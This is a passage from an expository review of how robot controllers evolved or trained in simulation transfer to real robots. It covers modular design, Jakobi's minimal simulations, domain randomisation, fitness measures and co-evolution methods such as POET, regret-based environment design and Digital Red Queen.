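Chocolate depends on its modules, and Hasselmann acknowledges in a doctoral thesis that writing them takes expertise in swarm robotics. This loses much of the appeal of evolution, which needs only a score. Hasselmann looks for a method that transfers as well as Chocolate but takes as little expertise as evolving a network.

The modules also limit what the search can find. None of Chocolate's twelve modules lets the robots send each other messages, so the group built an extended version, Gianduja, described in *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots endowed with local communication*. *AutoMoDe-Mate* (Mendiburu, Garzón Ramos and colleagues, 2022) similarly added a module for arranging robots in patterns. Both times, people had to realise that a new ability was needed and supply it. Chocolate's robots may therefore cope well with a floor that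 differs from the simulated one but still fail in a situation that calls for a behaviour the modules don't provide.

It is also unclear how much of Chocolate's success comes from restriction. All its behaviours except stopping have obstacle avoidance built in. In the evolved networks, obstacle avoidance had to evolve, and the real robots they controlled tended to end up clustered against the walls. Chocolate may have done better largely because somebody who understood robots had already solved that problem. The experiment with human designers has the same weakness, since the modules gave the designers tested ideas as well as limits. A cleaner experiment would give the evolved networks the same obstacle avoidance, or restrict them in a way that adds no knowledge.

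Critics can also object that the missions were simple. Hasselmann and colleagues reply that the missions are typical of what researchers currently attempt with fully automatic design. Harder missions exist, but people usually adapt the method to each one. In their view, the hard part of automatic design is handling many missions with no adjustment. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't show whether Chocolate would keep its lead on harder missions. The harder the mission, the more likely it is that no combination of four states and six behaviours will do it well.

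Some evolved controllers have transferred successfully on a larger scale. Birattari and colleagues themselves cite a swarm of ten aquatic robots that crossed the reality gap well on a stretch of water beside the Tagus in Lisbon. Its designers split the mission into four sub-tasks, evolved a controller for each and ran them in sequence, so here too people supplied some of the structure.

The size of the networks is a harder problem for the theory. EvoStick's network has no hidden layer and only 50 connections, and the largest fixed network in the 2021 study had about 350. A full Chocolate machine has four behaviours and sixteen transitions, many with their own numbers to tune, so it is not obviously simpler than EvoStick's network. The four-legged robot of Mouret and colleagues had a genome of two numbers, yet its evolved gaits covered about two-thirds less distance on the real floor than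 in simulation. Having few parameters evidently does not prevent such losses. It matters more whether the controllers that remain available depend on things the simulator gets wrong.

Much larger networks would not necessarily do even worse. Birattari and colleagues rely on findings about neural networks that date mostly from the 1990s. Since then, engineers have trained networks with enough parameters to memorise all their training examples, and many of these generalise well. Hasselmann and colleagues don't rule out neural networks. They consider the most promising direction for evolving them to be regularisation, a family of techniques that keep a network from fitting its training conditions too closely.

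### Moving controllers to another robot

The group has since tested whether overfitting also causes trouble when controllers are moved from one type of robot to another. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* compares the e-puck with the Mercator, a robot about three times its size with equivalent sensors. Chocolate and EvoStick each produced ten controllers per robot for each of three missions, 120 in all, and the researchers tested them in swarms of three robots. They then put the e-puck controllers on Mercators and vice versa.

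In simulation, EvoStick's networks did better than Chocolate's machines on the robot they were designed for, but worse when that robot was swapped for another. The researchers argue that the networks had overfitted the simulated model of the first robot and could not adjust to the second. The reversal supports their theory because it occurred entirely in simulation. Chocolate also did better after the swap in tests with real robots.

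Unexpectedly, the real Mercators did better than the real e-pucks when EvoStick designed networks for each robot separately, even though the researchers had developed EvoStick for the e-puck. The method and the type of network were the same for both robots, so the amount of freedom cannot explain the difference. The researchers conclude that the reality gap depends on the robot as well as on the design method.

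Running the design method again for the new robot worked better than reusing the controllers it had designed for the original one. Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in the journal version of the study, *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*. Rerunning the method is possible only when the designer knows the new robot in advance and has time to simulate it.

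## The view that a varied simulator is enough

The Brussels group limits what the search can build. Other researchers instead vary the simulator from trial to trial, so that a controller cannot score well by relying on any single version of it.

### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Nick Jakobi developed an early form of this view as a doctoral student at the University of Sussex. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), he argued that a crude simulation is good enough if controllers can't make use of the parts that are wrong. Most researchers in the mid-1990s believed that controllers would transfer to real robots only from a carefully measured simulation with the right amount of noise. Critics of that approach objected that, for complicated robots, such simulations would take so long to build and run that researchers might as well evolve on the real robot.

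He divided a simulation into two parts. The base set consists of the interactions between robot and environment that the task requires, such as the way a distance sensor responds to a wall. He called the rest implementation aspects. The programmer has to include them to make the simulation run, but they have no basis in reality. A controller should work on the real robot if it depends only on the base set and can tolerate errors in how the simulation models that set. A minimal simulation models only the base set and makes everything else too unreliable for evolution to use.

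Jakobi set out the method as seven steps in *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998). His earlier experiment with a Khepera robot illustrates them. The robot had to drive down a corridor, remember which side a lamp had shone from, and turn to that side at the T-junction.

1. Define the behaviour and the conditions in which the robot must perform it.
2. Identify the base set. Here it was the way the wheels move the robot, the way the infrared sensors respond to a straight wall, and the way the light sensors respond to a lamp.
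3. Model how the members of the base set interact and respond to the controller's commands. This model has to be right only while the robot is doing the task properly. Jakobi calculated movement from a small table and ignored momentum.
4. Model how the base set affects the controller's sensors. A second table gave rough distances to the walls of an endless corridor.
5. Design a fitness test with enough trials that only reliable controllers score highly. Jakobi averaged ten trials, and in each one he scored the distance travelled plus a bonus of 100 for the correct turn.
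6. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial. The corridor was between 13 and 23 centimetres wide, for example, and the lamp lit between 2 and 12 centimetres of it.
7. Vary the base set too, by about as much as the model might be wrong. In each trial the wheels pulled to one side by a different amount and the infrared sensors had a different range.

The simulation had no junction. When the robot reached the end of the corridor, the program turned it 90 degrees and put it in the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where a real T-maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made that stretch of wall produce high sensor readings in some trials, low ones in others and random ones in the rest. A controller that used those readings got inconsistent results, so selection favoured controllers that ignored them.

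Changing these features between trials is important. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey had earlier given a simulated Khepera more noise than the real robot has. The extra noise was present in every trial, and some controllers evolved to exploit it, so they scored reliably in simulation but failed badly on the robot.

### The T-maze and the triangle

Jakobi evolved networks for the T-maze for about 1,000 generations. This took four hours on a workstation, but would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot. He then put a typical network on a Khepera robot and ran it 20 times in each of three corridors, with the lamp on the left in half the runs. The robot turned the correct way in all 60 runs, including those in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, slightly narrower than any in the simulation.

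The second experiment used a camera that hangs from an overhead frame, or gantry, and moves around a black arena like a wheeled robot. The camera had to find a white triangle on one wall and move to it, ignoring a white square beside it. Jakobi's colleagues had already evolved controllers for this task on the physical gantry. Those controllers succeeded about 80% of the time in suitable light, but they failed if somebody opened the blinds and failed completely under the laboratory's "disco lights", a set of lamps flashing at different frequencies.

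Jakobi varied the simulated lighting rather than trying to make it accurate. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, a simulated pixel returned 14 to 15 for a white shape, 0 to 13 for a black wall, and any value for the floor or ceiling. Within these ranges, the values flickered in some trials, changed only when the robot turned in others, and stayed constant in the rest. A controller could therefore rely on white being brighter than black, but not on how bright either was.

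Under the disco lights, the evolved network reached the triangle in 98 of 100 runs with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and his body blocked the lights.

These results are excellent, but Jakobi reported tests of only one network on each robot, so they are better evidence of how reliable those two networks were than of how often the method produces such networks. The comparison with the earlier gantry controllers is also uneven, because Jakobi changed the type of network as well as the simulator. He had first tried the original type, but repeated runs in his simulation failed to evolve a reliable controller.

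A third experiment succeeded without random variation of the simulator. Jakobi evolved walking for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors, which would be very hard to simulate in full. He modelled only what happens when the robot walks well, with its belly off the ground and its supporting legs pushing the same way, and penalised controllers that broke these conditions. He states that the evolved controllers worked on the real robot, but gives no measurements. The experiment is better evidence for the third step of his recipe, modelling only successful behaviour, than for variation.

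### Choosing a score for varied conditions

Once the simulator varies, each controller has many scores, and selection needs a single number. Let ξ₁ to ξₙ be the contexts in which a controller c is tested and S(c, ξᵢ) its score in the i-th. The usual choice, and Jakobi's, is the mean:

F_mean(c) = (1/n) Σᵢ S(c, ξᵢ).

A more cautious designer can use the lowest score:

F_worst(c) = minᵢ S(c, ξᵢ).

The mean of the worst fraction, or tail fitness, lies between these two. If s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ are the scores in order from lowest to highest, and k is the number of scores in the chosen fraction, it is

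F_tail(c) = (1/k)(s₁ + … + sₖ).

This is the worst case when k = 1 and the mean when k = n. Here are two imaginary walking controllers, tested on five floors.

| Friction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Mean | Worst case | Mean of worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 57.5 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A has the higher mean, but B does better in the worst case and on the average of the worst two or three floors. A averages 70 on its worst three floors and 76.25 on its worst four, where it overtakes B. Which controller is better depends on what happens when A slips. The mean is a sensible score if A only arrives late, but the worst case is safer if A falls downstairs.

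The mean also depends on how often each floor comes up. If only one floor in twenty had a friction of 0.5, A's mean would rise to about 91. When designers choose the simulator's ranges and probabilities, they are also deciding which failures will have little effect on selection.

None of the three scores contains any information about a sixth floor with a friction of 0.2. Despite its steady 75, B could fall over there while A kept walking.

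### Domain randomisation and automatic widening

Around 2017, researchers who train robots with gradient methods began to use a similar approach, domain randomisation. They usually start from a full physics simulator and draw parameters such as mass, friction, lighting and camera position at random for each training episode. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, writes the objective as

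max over θ of E[J(π_θ; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p.

Here π_θ is a controller with parameters θ, J is its expected score in a simulator with settings ξ, and p is the distribution the designer chose for those settings. This is again the mean score across settings, so standard domain randomisation would select controller A.

*GzDRL* (2026) compares controllers for a simulated drone that balances a pendulum, some trained with fixed physics and others with masses, inertias and motor response times that varied by up to 10%. The randomised controllers scored slightly lower during training, with 398 points against 428, but higher over 1,000 randomised test episodes, with 643 against 440. Scores varied widely between episodes. The comparison shows that training with varied physics helps controllers cope with varied physics in simulation, but it doesn't show whether this helps on a real drone, because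 all the tests were simulated.

Choosing the ranges by hand is laborious. OpenAI automated the choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Its method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single simulated world that matches measurements of the real robot and widens the range of each parameter as the controller improves.

Suppose the friction range has grown to 0.6–0.8. From time to time, the algorithm sets the friction to one of the limits, say 0.6, draws every other parameter at random from its current range and records how well the controller does. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the limit moves outwards, perhaps to 0.58. If it is below a lower threshold, the limit moves back to 0.62. Otherwise the limit stays put. The difficulty therefore rises only as fast as the controller can handle. OpenAI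 used gradient-based reinforcement learning, but the widening rule needs only performance scores, so it would work with evolution too.

The controller turned the faces of a real cube with a five-fingered hand. Training took about 13,000 years of simulated experience, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI teaches a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube* (2019).

By 2026 engineers were combining randomisation with other methods. They first measured the real robot to reduce the uncertainty, then randomised what they couldn't measure. Many also trained on simulated and real data together. *Physical AI* cites a study of robots pushing objects in which mixing the two throughout training worked better than training in simulation first and adjusting the controller on real data afterwards. Some controllers also estimated the current conditions while acting and adapted to them, instead of relying on one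 fixed response.

Researchers also use randomisation with vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The 2026 study *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* varied the background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position in these models' simulated training data.

Models trained on unvaried data did poorly on a real robot, and those trained with all five factors varied at once did best. Table height and camera position mattered more than appearance. Changing the settings at every frame worked better than changing them once per episode. Jakobi warned against noise with the same character in every trial, because a controller can learn to use it. Changing the settings at every frame may seem to go against that advice, but it exposed the models to a wider range of scenes.

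The Rubik's cube is still a popular test. A four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, trained in simulation, has solved a 4.6-kilogram cube three times with its paws, according to Digitec's *ETH robot dog solves Rubik's Cube with its paws*. In separate tests, it tipped the cube over in all 15 attempts but completed only 10 of 15 clockwise turns. Robot hands from the company Genesis AI also solve the cube, but they learned from people wearing sensor gloves and from online videos, according to TechRadar's *Cette main robotique qui s'essuie les doigts après avoir touché un œuf*.

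### What variation costs

Each extra context adds a trial for every candidate. In the T-maze experiment, Jakobi tested each new controller ten times and retested both its parents, which made 30 trials per offspring. With one trial per offspring, the same number of generations would have taken about 17 days of simulated time instead of 17 months. Testing every combination of parameter values soon becomes impractical, since six parameters with five values each already give 15,625 contexts.

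Designers therefore sample contexts at random, which makes selection noisy. Suppose controllers A and B each walk on ten floors drawn at random from the five in the table. A has the higher true mean, but its sampled mean falls below B's whenever it draws the slippery floor three times or more, which happens in about 32% of tests. The worst-case score can instead overrate A, because in about 11% of tests A never meets the slippery floor and its worst score is then 95.

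Ranges that are too wide can also make a controller over-cautious. If some simulated floors are almost frictionless, a slow shuffle may score better on average than a fast walk, even though the real floor is dry. If fitness is instead a controller's worst score on any floor, a single floor on which every controller falls gives them all the same fitness, so selection cannot favor any of them.

Too much variation also hinders gradient training. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large random ranges make training diverge, and its method widens the ranges only after the controller reaches a set success rate. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) cites experiments in which moving the simulated camera helped transfer but too much randomisation hindered it. Automatic widening reduces this problem, because a range stops growing when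 the controller begins to fail at its edge.

### Better noise and more tolerant controllers

Designers might be able to use less noise if it were more realistic. Simulators usually give each sensor independent noise, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, found that real sensors often fluctuate together. She placed two light sensors an inch apart and recorded them for a minute. Their readings had a correlation of 5% with a bulb one foot away, 85% with the bulb two feet away, and 98% in a darkened room.

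Meeden modelled the reading of sensor i as

sᵢ = bᵢ + d + eᵢ,

where bᵢ is the noise-free value, d is noise shared by the whole group of sensors and eᵢ is noise in that sensor alone. If d and eᵢ are independent, with variances σ_d² and σ_e², the correlation between two sensors' noise is σ_d²/(σ_d² + σ_e²). This matters to a robot that steers towards a light by comparing its left and right sensors. Shared noise cancels out in the comparison, whereas independent noise does not, so a simulator with only independent noise makes the comparison look less useful than it is.

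She evolved Khepera controllers to face a light, ten times with each noise model. With 5% noise, controllers from the correlated model lost less performance on transfer, but the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant only after further evolution on the real robot, when they averaged 0.795 and the other controllers 0.763 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10% noise, the two models performed about equally well. The sensor measurements are convincing, but the benefit for transfer was small.

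Designers can also choose a controller that corrects small errors by itself. In *Constructing Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots using the ENSO Neuroevolution Approach*, Valsalam, Hiller and colleagues evolved a network with one module for each leg of a four-legged robot. ENSO (Evolution of Network Symmetry and mOdularity) starts with four identical modules and identical connections, and mutations gradually make some of them different. Each module receives the angles of all four legs, so when one leg falls behind, the others can adjust. Mathematical work on such coupled systems shows that they can produce steady rhythms that survive small disturbances.

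Valsalam and colleagues simulated the robot as a few blocks and cylinders with the right masses. They added two kinds of motor noise. One was a fluctuation with a standard deviation of 2.5%, and the other was a drift with a standard deviation of 20% that changed only a few times per test. The evolved trot worked on the real robot on both linoleum and carpet.

They compared it with a hand-designed controller that kept each leg in time with a fixed rhythm. When they cut the motors' top speed by 10%, the hand-designed controller lost its coordination, but the evolved one still worked after a cut of 60%. When one leg started half a turn out of step, the evolved controller corrected it in about two seconds, while the hand-designed one took more than thirty. The hand-designed controller was a weak baseline, since its rhythm could not slow down to suit weaker motors. The experiment also combined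 symmetry with noise, so it does not show how much each contributed.

### Knowing what to vary

The main objection to this view is that designers can vary only what they have thought of. Jakobi himself wrote that the hardest part of making implementation aspects unreliable is identifying them, and that for many robots the dynamics of successful behaviour may not be obvious in advance. Automatic widening does not remove this difficulty because, as a second survey also called *Physical AI* (2026) points out, it adjusts only the parameters that someone has selected for randomisation.

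Noise in the simulator did not prepare the Brussels swarm networks for getting stuck against real walls. *Noise is all you need to bridge the sim-to-real locomotion gap* (2026), by the robot maker Menlo, gives a more recent example. The paper attributes failures of walking robots to late control messages and programs that missed their deadlines, rather than to small errors in friction. Randomising only the physics would have missed these causes.

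Supporters can reply that a controller doesn't need to have met the exact problem, only something that disturbs it in a similar way. OpenAI's researchers used random neural networks to generate disturbances, hoping to cover physical effects they had not modelled. They also gave the controller a memory, and conjectured that with enough variety in training it would learn to adjust to whatever world it was in. Jakobi's method instead requires a list of what the controller may use. A designer can often write that list without knowing everything that could go wrong; Jakobi's gantry simulation, for example, contained no model of the disco lights.

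Another reply is to base the ranges on real data. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) describes methods that fit the distribution of simulator settings to recordings from the real robot, and reports that they have transferred better than ranges tuned by hand. This removes some of the guesswork in choosing values, but it cannot correct errors in the simulator's equations. The theoretical guarantees are also limited. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds on the gap between simulation and reality under domain randomisation assume a finite set of actions, whereas most robots can vary their motor commands continuously.

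These replies are strongest for disturbances that resemble something in the simulator, and weaker when the new situation calls for a behaviour that no simulated trial rewarded. Jakobi's approach also gives up some of what makes evolution attractive, because if the designer decides which features a controller may rely on, evolution can't discover a useful one that the designer overlooked.

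## The view that the challenges should evolve with the agents

Designers who randomise a simulator eventually run out of ideas for what to vary. Supporters of co-evolution therefore let the search generate many of the challenges, which get harder as the agents improve.

The simplest way to make the challenges evolve with the agents is competition. If hunters and prey evolve together in a simulator, every improvement in the prey makes the hunters' task harder, and vice versa. Biologists call this Red Queen dynamics, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

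Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that competition with rivals is not enough. Two robots that evolve to push each other off a pedestal will get better at pushing, but nothing in the contest requires them to cross a ditch. In nature the problems evolve too, as when evolution produced both tall trees and the giraffes that eat from them. Wang and colleagues also doubt that people can plan the sequence of tasks that leads to a difficult skill, because the useful intermediate tasks often look nothing like the final one.

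### How POET works

POET grew out of an earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, in which Brant and Stanley evolved mazes together with neural networks that solved them. A maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it, and a network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze. The mazes became more complex, but the algorithm did not reward networks for improving on a maze they could already solve. It also deleted any maze that the current networks could not solve, even if they could have solved it after a little training.

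POET gives each environment its own agent and trains that agent there. Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. The environments were obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground.

1. It starts with an easy, flat course and an untrained walker.
2. It copies courses whose walkers are doing well and makes small changes to the obstacles.
3. It tries existing walkers on each new course and discards courses that are too easy or too hard.
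4. It trains each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy.
5. From time to time it tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
6. It returns to step 2.

Suppose a walker can clear a 20-centimetre stump, but none can yet clear a 30-centimetre one. Minimal criterion coevolution would delete the higher stump. POET would probably keep it, because a walker that nearly clears it is likely to succeed after some training.

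Exchanging walkers in step 5 helps when training gets stuck. A walker on flat ground might shuffle along on one knee and never improve, because every small change to its gait makes it slower. Another walker might have learned to stand up because it had to clear stumps. If it is also faster on flat ground, it replaces the shuffling walker.

In a single run, POET invented and solved a variety of difficult courses. Training a new walker directly on those courses failed, and so did a curriculum that moved step by step from an easy course towards each of them. Wang and colleagues found that the exchanges were essential to POET's success. The comparison somewhat favours POET because it used only courses POET had already solved, which excluded any that the other methods could solve and POET could not.

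These results are better evidence that POET can reach difficult skills than that it produces robust agents. Each walker specializes in its own course, so a robot facing a new course would still need a way to choose among the walkers.

### Regret as a measure of useful difficulty

Instead of a collection of specialists, many researchers want one agent that copes with every level, and they look for a teacher that can choose its training levels. They call this unsupervised environment design. A teacher that simply looks for the agent's lowest scores tends to produce impossible levels, such as a maze with the goal walled in on all sides. The regret used in the cheese-maze experiments avoids this. For an agent with policy π on a level θ, it is

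Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ) − U(π),

where U is the expected score on that level and π*_θ is the best policy for it. Here are three imaginary levels.

| Level | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Long maze | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that minimises the agent's score picks the walled-in goal, from which the agent can learn nothing, whereas one that maximises regret picks the long maze.

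Regret also comes with a theoretical guarantee, summarised in *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024). If the teacher and the agent reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, the agent's largest regret on any level is as small as possible. But the guarantee covers only levels the teacher can make, and training may never reach the equilibrium.

The best possible score is usually unknown. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces it with the score of a second agent. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes the method. A teacher network generates levels for two students, the protagonist P and the antagonist A, and the estimated regret is

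V(π_A) − V(π_P),

where V is a student's expected score on the level. The teacher and the antagonist learn to increase this difference and the protagonist learns to reduce it. An impossible level earns the teacher nothing, because both students fail. Unfortunately, a level that is merely very hard can also earn it nothing. If the antagonist scores 0.15 on the long maze and the protagonist 0.1, the estimated regret is 0.05, although the true regret is 0.7.

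Teacher networks are also hard to train. ACCEL, the method introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), evolves the levels without a teacher network. It makes small edits to levels on which the student had high regret and keeps the edited levels that also produce high regret. The levels start simple and become more complex as the student improves. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023), a survey, mentions an agent that solved a maze on a much larger grid than any evolved during its training.

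### Where the estimates mislead

ACCEL has no antagonist, so it has to estimate regret from the student's own experience. One common estimate, MaxMC, is

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t)).

R_max is the highest score the student has achieved on the level, T is the number of time steps, and V(o_t) is the student's prediction, from what it observes at step t, of the reward still to come. Another estimate, positive value loss, averages how much better things turned out than the student predicted, counting only the cases where they turned out better.

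Both estimates depend on how well the student predicts its own success. Suppose it always solves a certain maze and scores 1, but sees only the nearest walls and so predicts 0.6 on average. Its true regret is 0, but MaxMC gives 0.4. In another maze, a score of 1 is also possible, but the student has never scored above 0 and predicts 0.3. Its true regret there is 1, but MaxMC gives −0.3. Choosing the maze with the higher estimate would therefore mean training the student on the one it has already mastered.

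Rutherford and colleagues found something like this in practice. They built a simulator called JaxNav, in which a wheeled robot uses distance readings to find its way to a goal. They took an agent trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC did not correlate with how much the agent could learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often it already succeeded. Positive value loss did a little better, but it varied so much that many solved levels still got high priority. The researchers suspect that the agent predicts badly because it sees so little of its surroundings.

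With several robots in the same arena, the leading regret-based methods did no better than plain domain randomisation. Regret itself seems a sound target, since it worked well in settings simple enough for it to be calculated exactly. This fits the cheese-maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which the most reliable method also needed the exact best score.

As a remedy, Rutherford and colleagues propose a much simpler measure. If the agent solves a level in a fraction p of its attempts, the level's learnability is

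p(1 − p).

A level's learnability is the agent's success rate multiplied by its failure rate. It is 0.25 for a level that the agent solves half the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and zero for levels it always or never solves. The method typically tries the agent on 5,000 random levels and stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels come from this store and half are new random levels. The method did better than domain randomisation, ACCEL and another regret-based method in all four test domains.

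Learnability also has a limitation, because it gives zero to any level the agent has never solved, whether the level is impossible or only slightly too hard. POET's filter can at least keep a course on which a walker makes good progress without finishing.

Earlier researchers had mostly tested agents on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found the ones on which each agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again in case the first results were bad luck. The average success in these reruns is the tail fitness from the previous section, used here as a test. It is a demanding measure of robustness within the generator's range, but it does not show how an agent copes with levels of a different kind.

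### Choosing rivals and levels together

The difficulty of a competitive game depends on both the opponent and the environment. In the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) developed MAESTRO, a method that selects the two together. It keeps a population of opponents and stores a separate set of high-regret environments for each.

A teacher that chooses opponents and levels separately can miss an agent's worst weakness. In an imaginary racing example, the agent's regret against opponent A is 0.5 on both of two tracks. Against opponent B, it is 0 on the first track and 0.9 on the second. Opponent A and the second track have the higher average regrets, so the teacher would pair them, which gives a regret of 0.5, and miss the regret of 0.9 against B on the second track. Samvelyan found cases of this kind when he measured regret for many combinations of opponents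 and levels.

He trained agents on a laser-tag game and on car racing. As training went on, the laser-tag levels gained walls and the tracks gained sharp turns. He then tested the agents on laser-tag levels designed by people and on copies of Formula 1 tracks, none of which had appeared in training. These test robustness better than new levels from the same generator would, although the rules and physics stayed the same.

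Evolving challenges can also expose weaknesses in an agent that has finished training. Samvelyan's MADRID searched for situations in which TiZero, a strong football-playing program, did much worse than other programs would have done. It divided the pitch into 160 areas and looked for a bad situation with the ball in each, to avoid finding the same weakness repeatedly. One of the situations it found involved the offside rule. Samvelyan also used evolutionary search to find many kinds of prompts that provoke undesirable answers from language models. Such tests can guide repairs, but they don't improve the agent by themselves.

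### Rivals that go round in circles

Competing agents can keep changing without getting better, as in rock-paper-scissors. If most agents play rock, paper does well. Scissors then beats paper, and rock beats scissors. Each new generation has high fitness because it beats the one before, but the hundredth may be no stronger than the first.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns to carry out one instruction. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code, and wins by being the last one running. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and mutated the warriors. The MAP-Elites algorithm then selected among them, keeping the best warrior of each behavioural type.

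Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written programs. On average, each warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human programs, which shows how narrowly it had adapted to its own opponent. Together, the warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the programs. That figure does not measure robustness, because a program was counted if any one warrior beat or tied it, and every program had been the target of one of the runs.

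They then let the opposition grow. Each run began with one human program, w₀. In every later round t, the algorithm looked for the warrior that did best against a history of earlier ones:

w_t = arg max over w of E[Fitness(w; w_{t−K}, …, w_{t−1})].

K is the length of the history, which in early rounds includes every champion so far. With K = 1, a new warrior has to beat only the previous champion. The full version used K = 10.

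Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 starting programs and tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human programs. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied a larger share of the human programs. One champion, chosen as an example, beat or tied 85% of them.

The share rose at every history length, including K = 1, so a changing opponent seems to encourage general strategies even without a long history. A longer history reduced cycles, in which champion a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Kumar and colleagues counted 77% fewer of these at K = 10 than at K = 1. With a longer history, a warrior has to beat several earlier champions, so a strategy that only counters the latest one is not enough.

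The paper calls the 317 test programs "unseen", and the web summary, Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, contrasts the method with training on the test set. But the paper does not state whether the 96 starting programs were among the 317. Any overlap would make little difference to the averages, because each run started from a single human program and so could have included at most one of the test programs, or 0.3%.

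Some of the gain may also come from better starting material and a longer search. Each round began its search with the earlier champions, which in the paper's notation include the human program, so some evolved warriors may have inherited human code. The 294 single-opponent runs had no such starting material. The later rounds also built on all the search before them, and the paper reports no run of the same total length against one fixed opponent.

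Progress also slowed as the rounds went on. Warriors from separate runs became more alike in behaviour, although their source code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The similarity in behaviour suggests that the runs were approaching a strategy that works well against many opponents, but warriors that behave alike may also share a weakness.

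### Forgetting earlier challenges

An agent that adapts to new challenges may lose its ability to handle old ones. One remedy is to keep the old agents as well. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *COvolve*, using grid mazes with locked doors, a two-dimensional arena full of obstacles, and a simulated city where the agent drives a car. A language model, GPT-5.2, wrote both the environments and the agents as Python programs.

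In each round, the model proposes several variants of an earlier agent, and the one that does best in the newest environment joins the collection of agents. The system then tests every agent in every environment and calculates how to mix the agents. Finally, the model proposes several variants of the newest environment, and the one in which the mixture does worst joins the collection of environments.

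If m_ij is the success rate of agent i in environment j, and p_i is the probability of using agent i, the mixture is

p* = arg max over p of min over j of Σ_i p_i m_ij.

A Nash equilibrium strategy here chooses between agents at random, with probabilities that make the lowest average success rate across the mazes as high as possible. Suppose an old agent succeeds in 100% of attempts in the old maze and 20% in the new one, while a new agent succeeds in 40% and 80%. The old agent's worst result is 20% and the new agent's is 40%. Using the old agent one time in three raises the worst result to 60%, because the average success rate is then 60% in both mazes. A single attempt still depends on which agent is chosen, and in the old maze two attempts in three would go to the new agent, which usually fails there.

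Sygkounas and colleagues compared three strategies: always using the latest agent, choosing among all the agents with equal probability, and using COvolve's Nash mixture. As the environments accumulated, the latest agent did worse on earlier ones, while the mixture continued to perform well. This part of the test favors the mixture, because COvolve calculated its probabilities from results in the same environments.

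They then tried all three strategies in standard environments that had not appeared during co-evolution. The table gives the average success over two runs of the whole process and, for the driving test, the standard deviation between runs.

| Unseen environment | Latest agent | Equal mixture | Nash mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
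| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in a second town | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |

The latest agent did as well as the Nash mixture in every maze. They differed only on the driving test, and two runs are too few to be sure of a difference of that size. The equal mixture did badly, presumably because it used early, weak agents as much as later ones.

Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the standard environments were "substantially simpler" than the evolved ones. The evolved mazes typically had several locked doors that the agent had to open in the right order, while the unseen mazes had at most one. Success in the unseen mazes does show, as they argue, that the agents did not overfit to particular mazes, but it required little of the extra skill that co-evolution was supposed to give them. A picture of the test environments also includes a much harder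 standard maze, but they report no score for it.

The best maze agent was also a planning program, which searched for a route using a complete map of the maze. Such a planner should handle most simple mazes, so its success may owe as much to the language model's knowledge of search algorithms as to the evolved environments. But the language model failed when it had to write an agent for the hardest environment directly, so the intermediate challenges seem to have been necessary, as with POET.

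### Difficulty of the wrong kind

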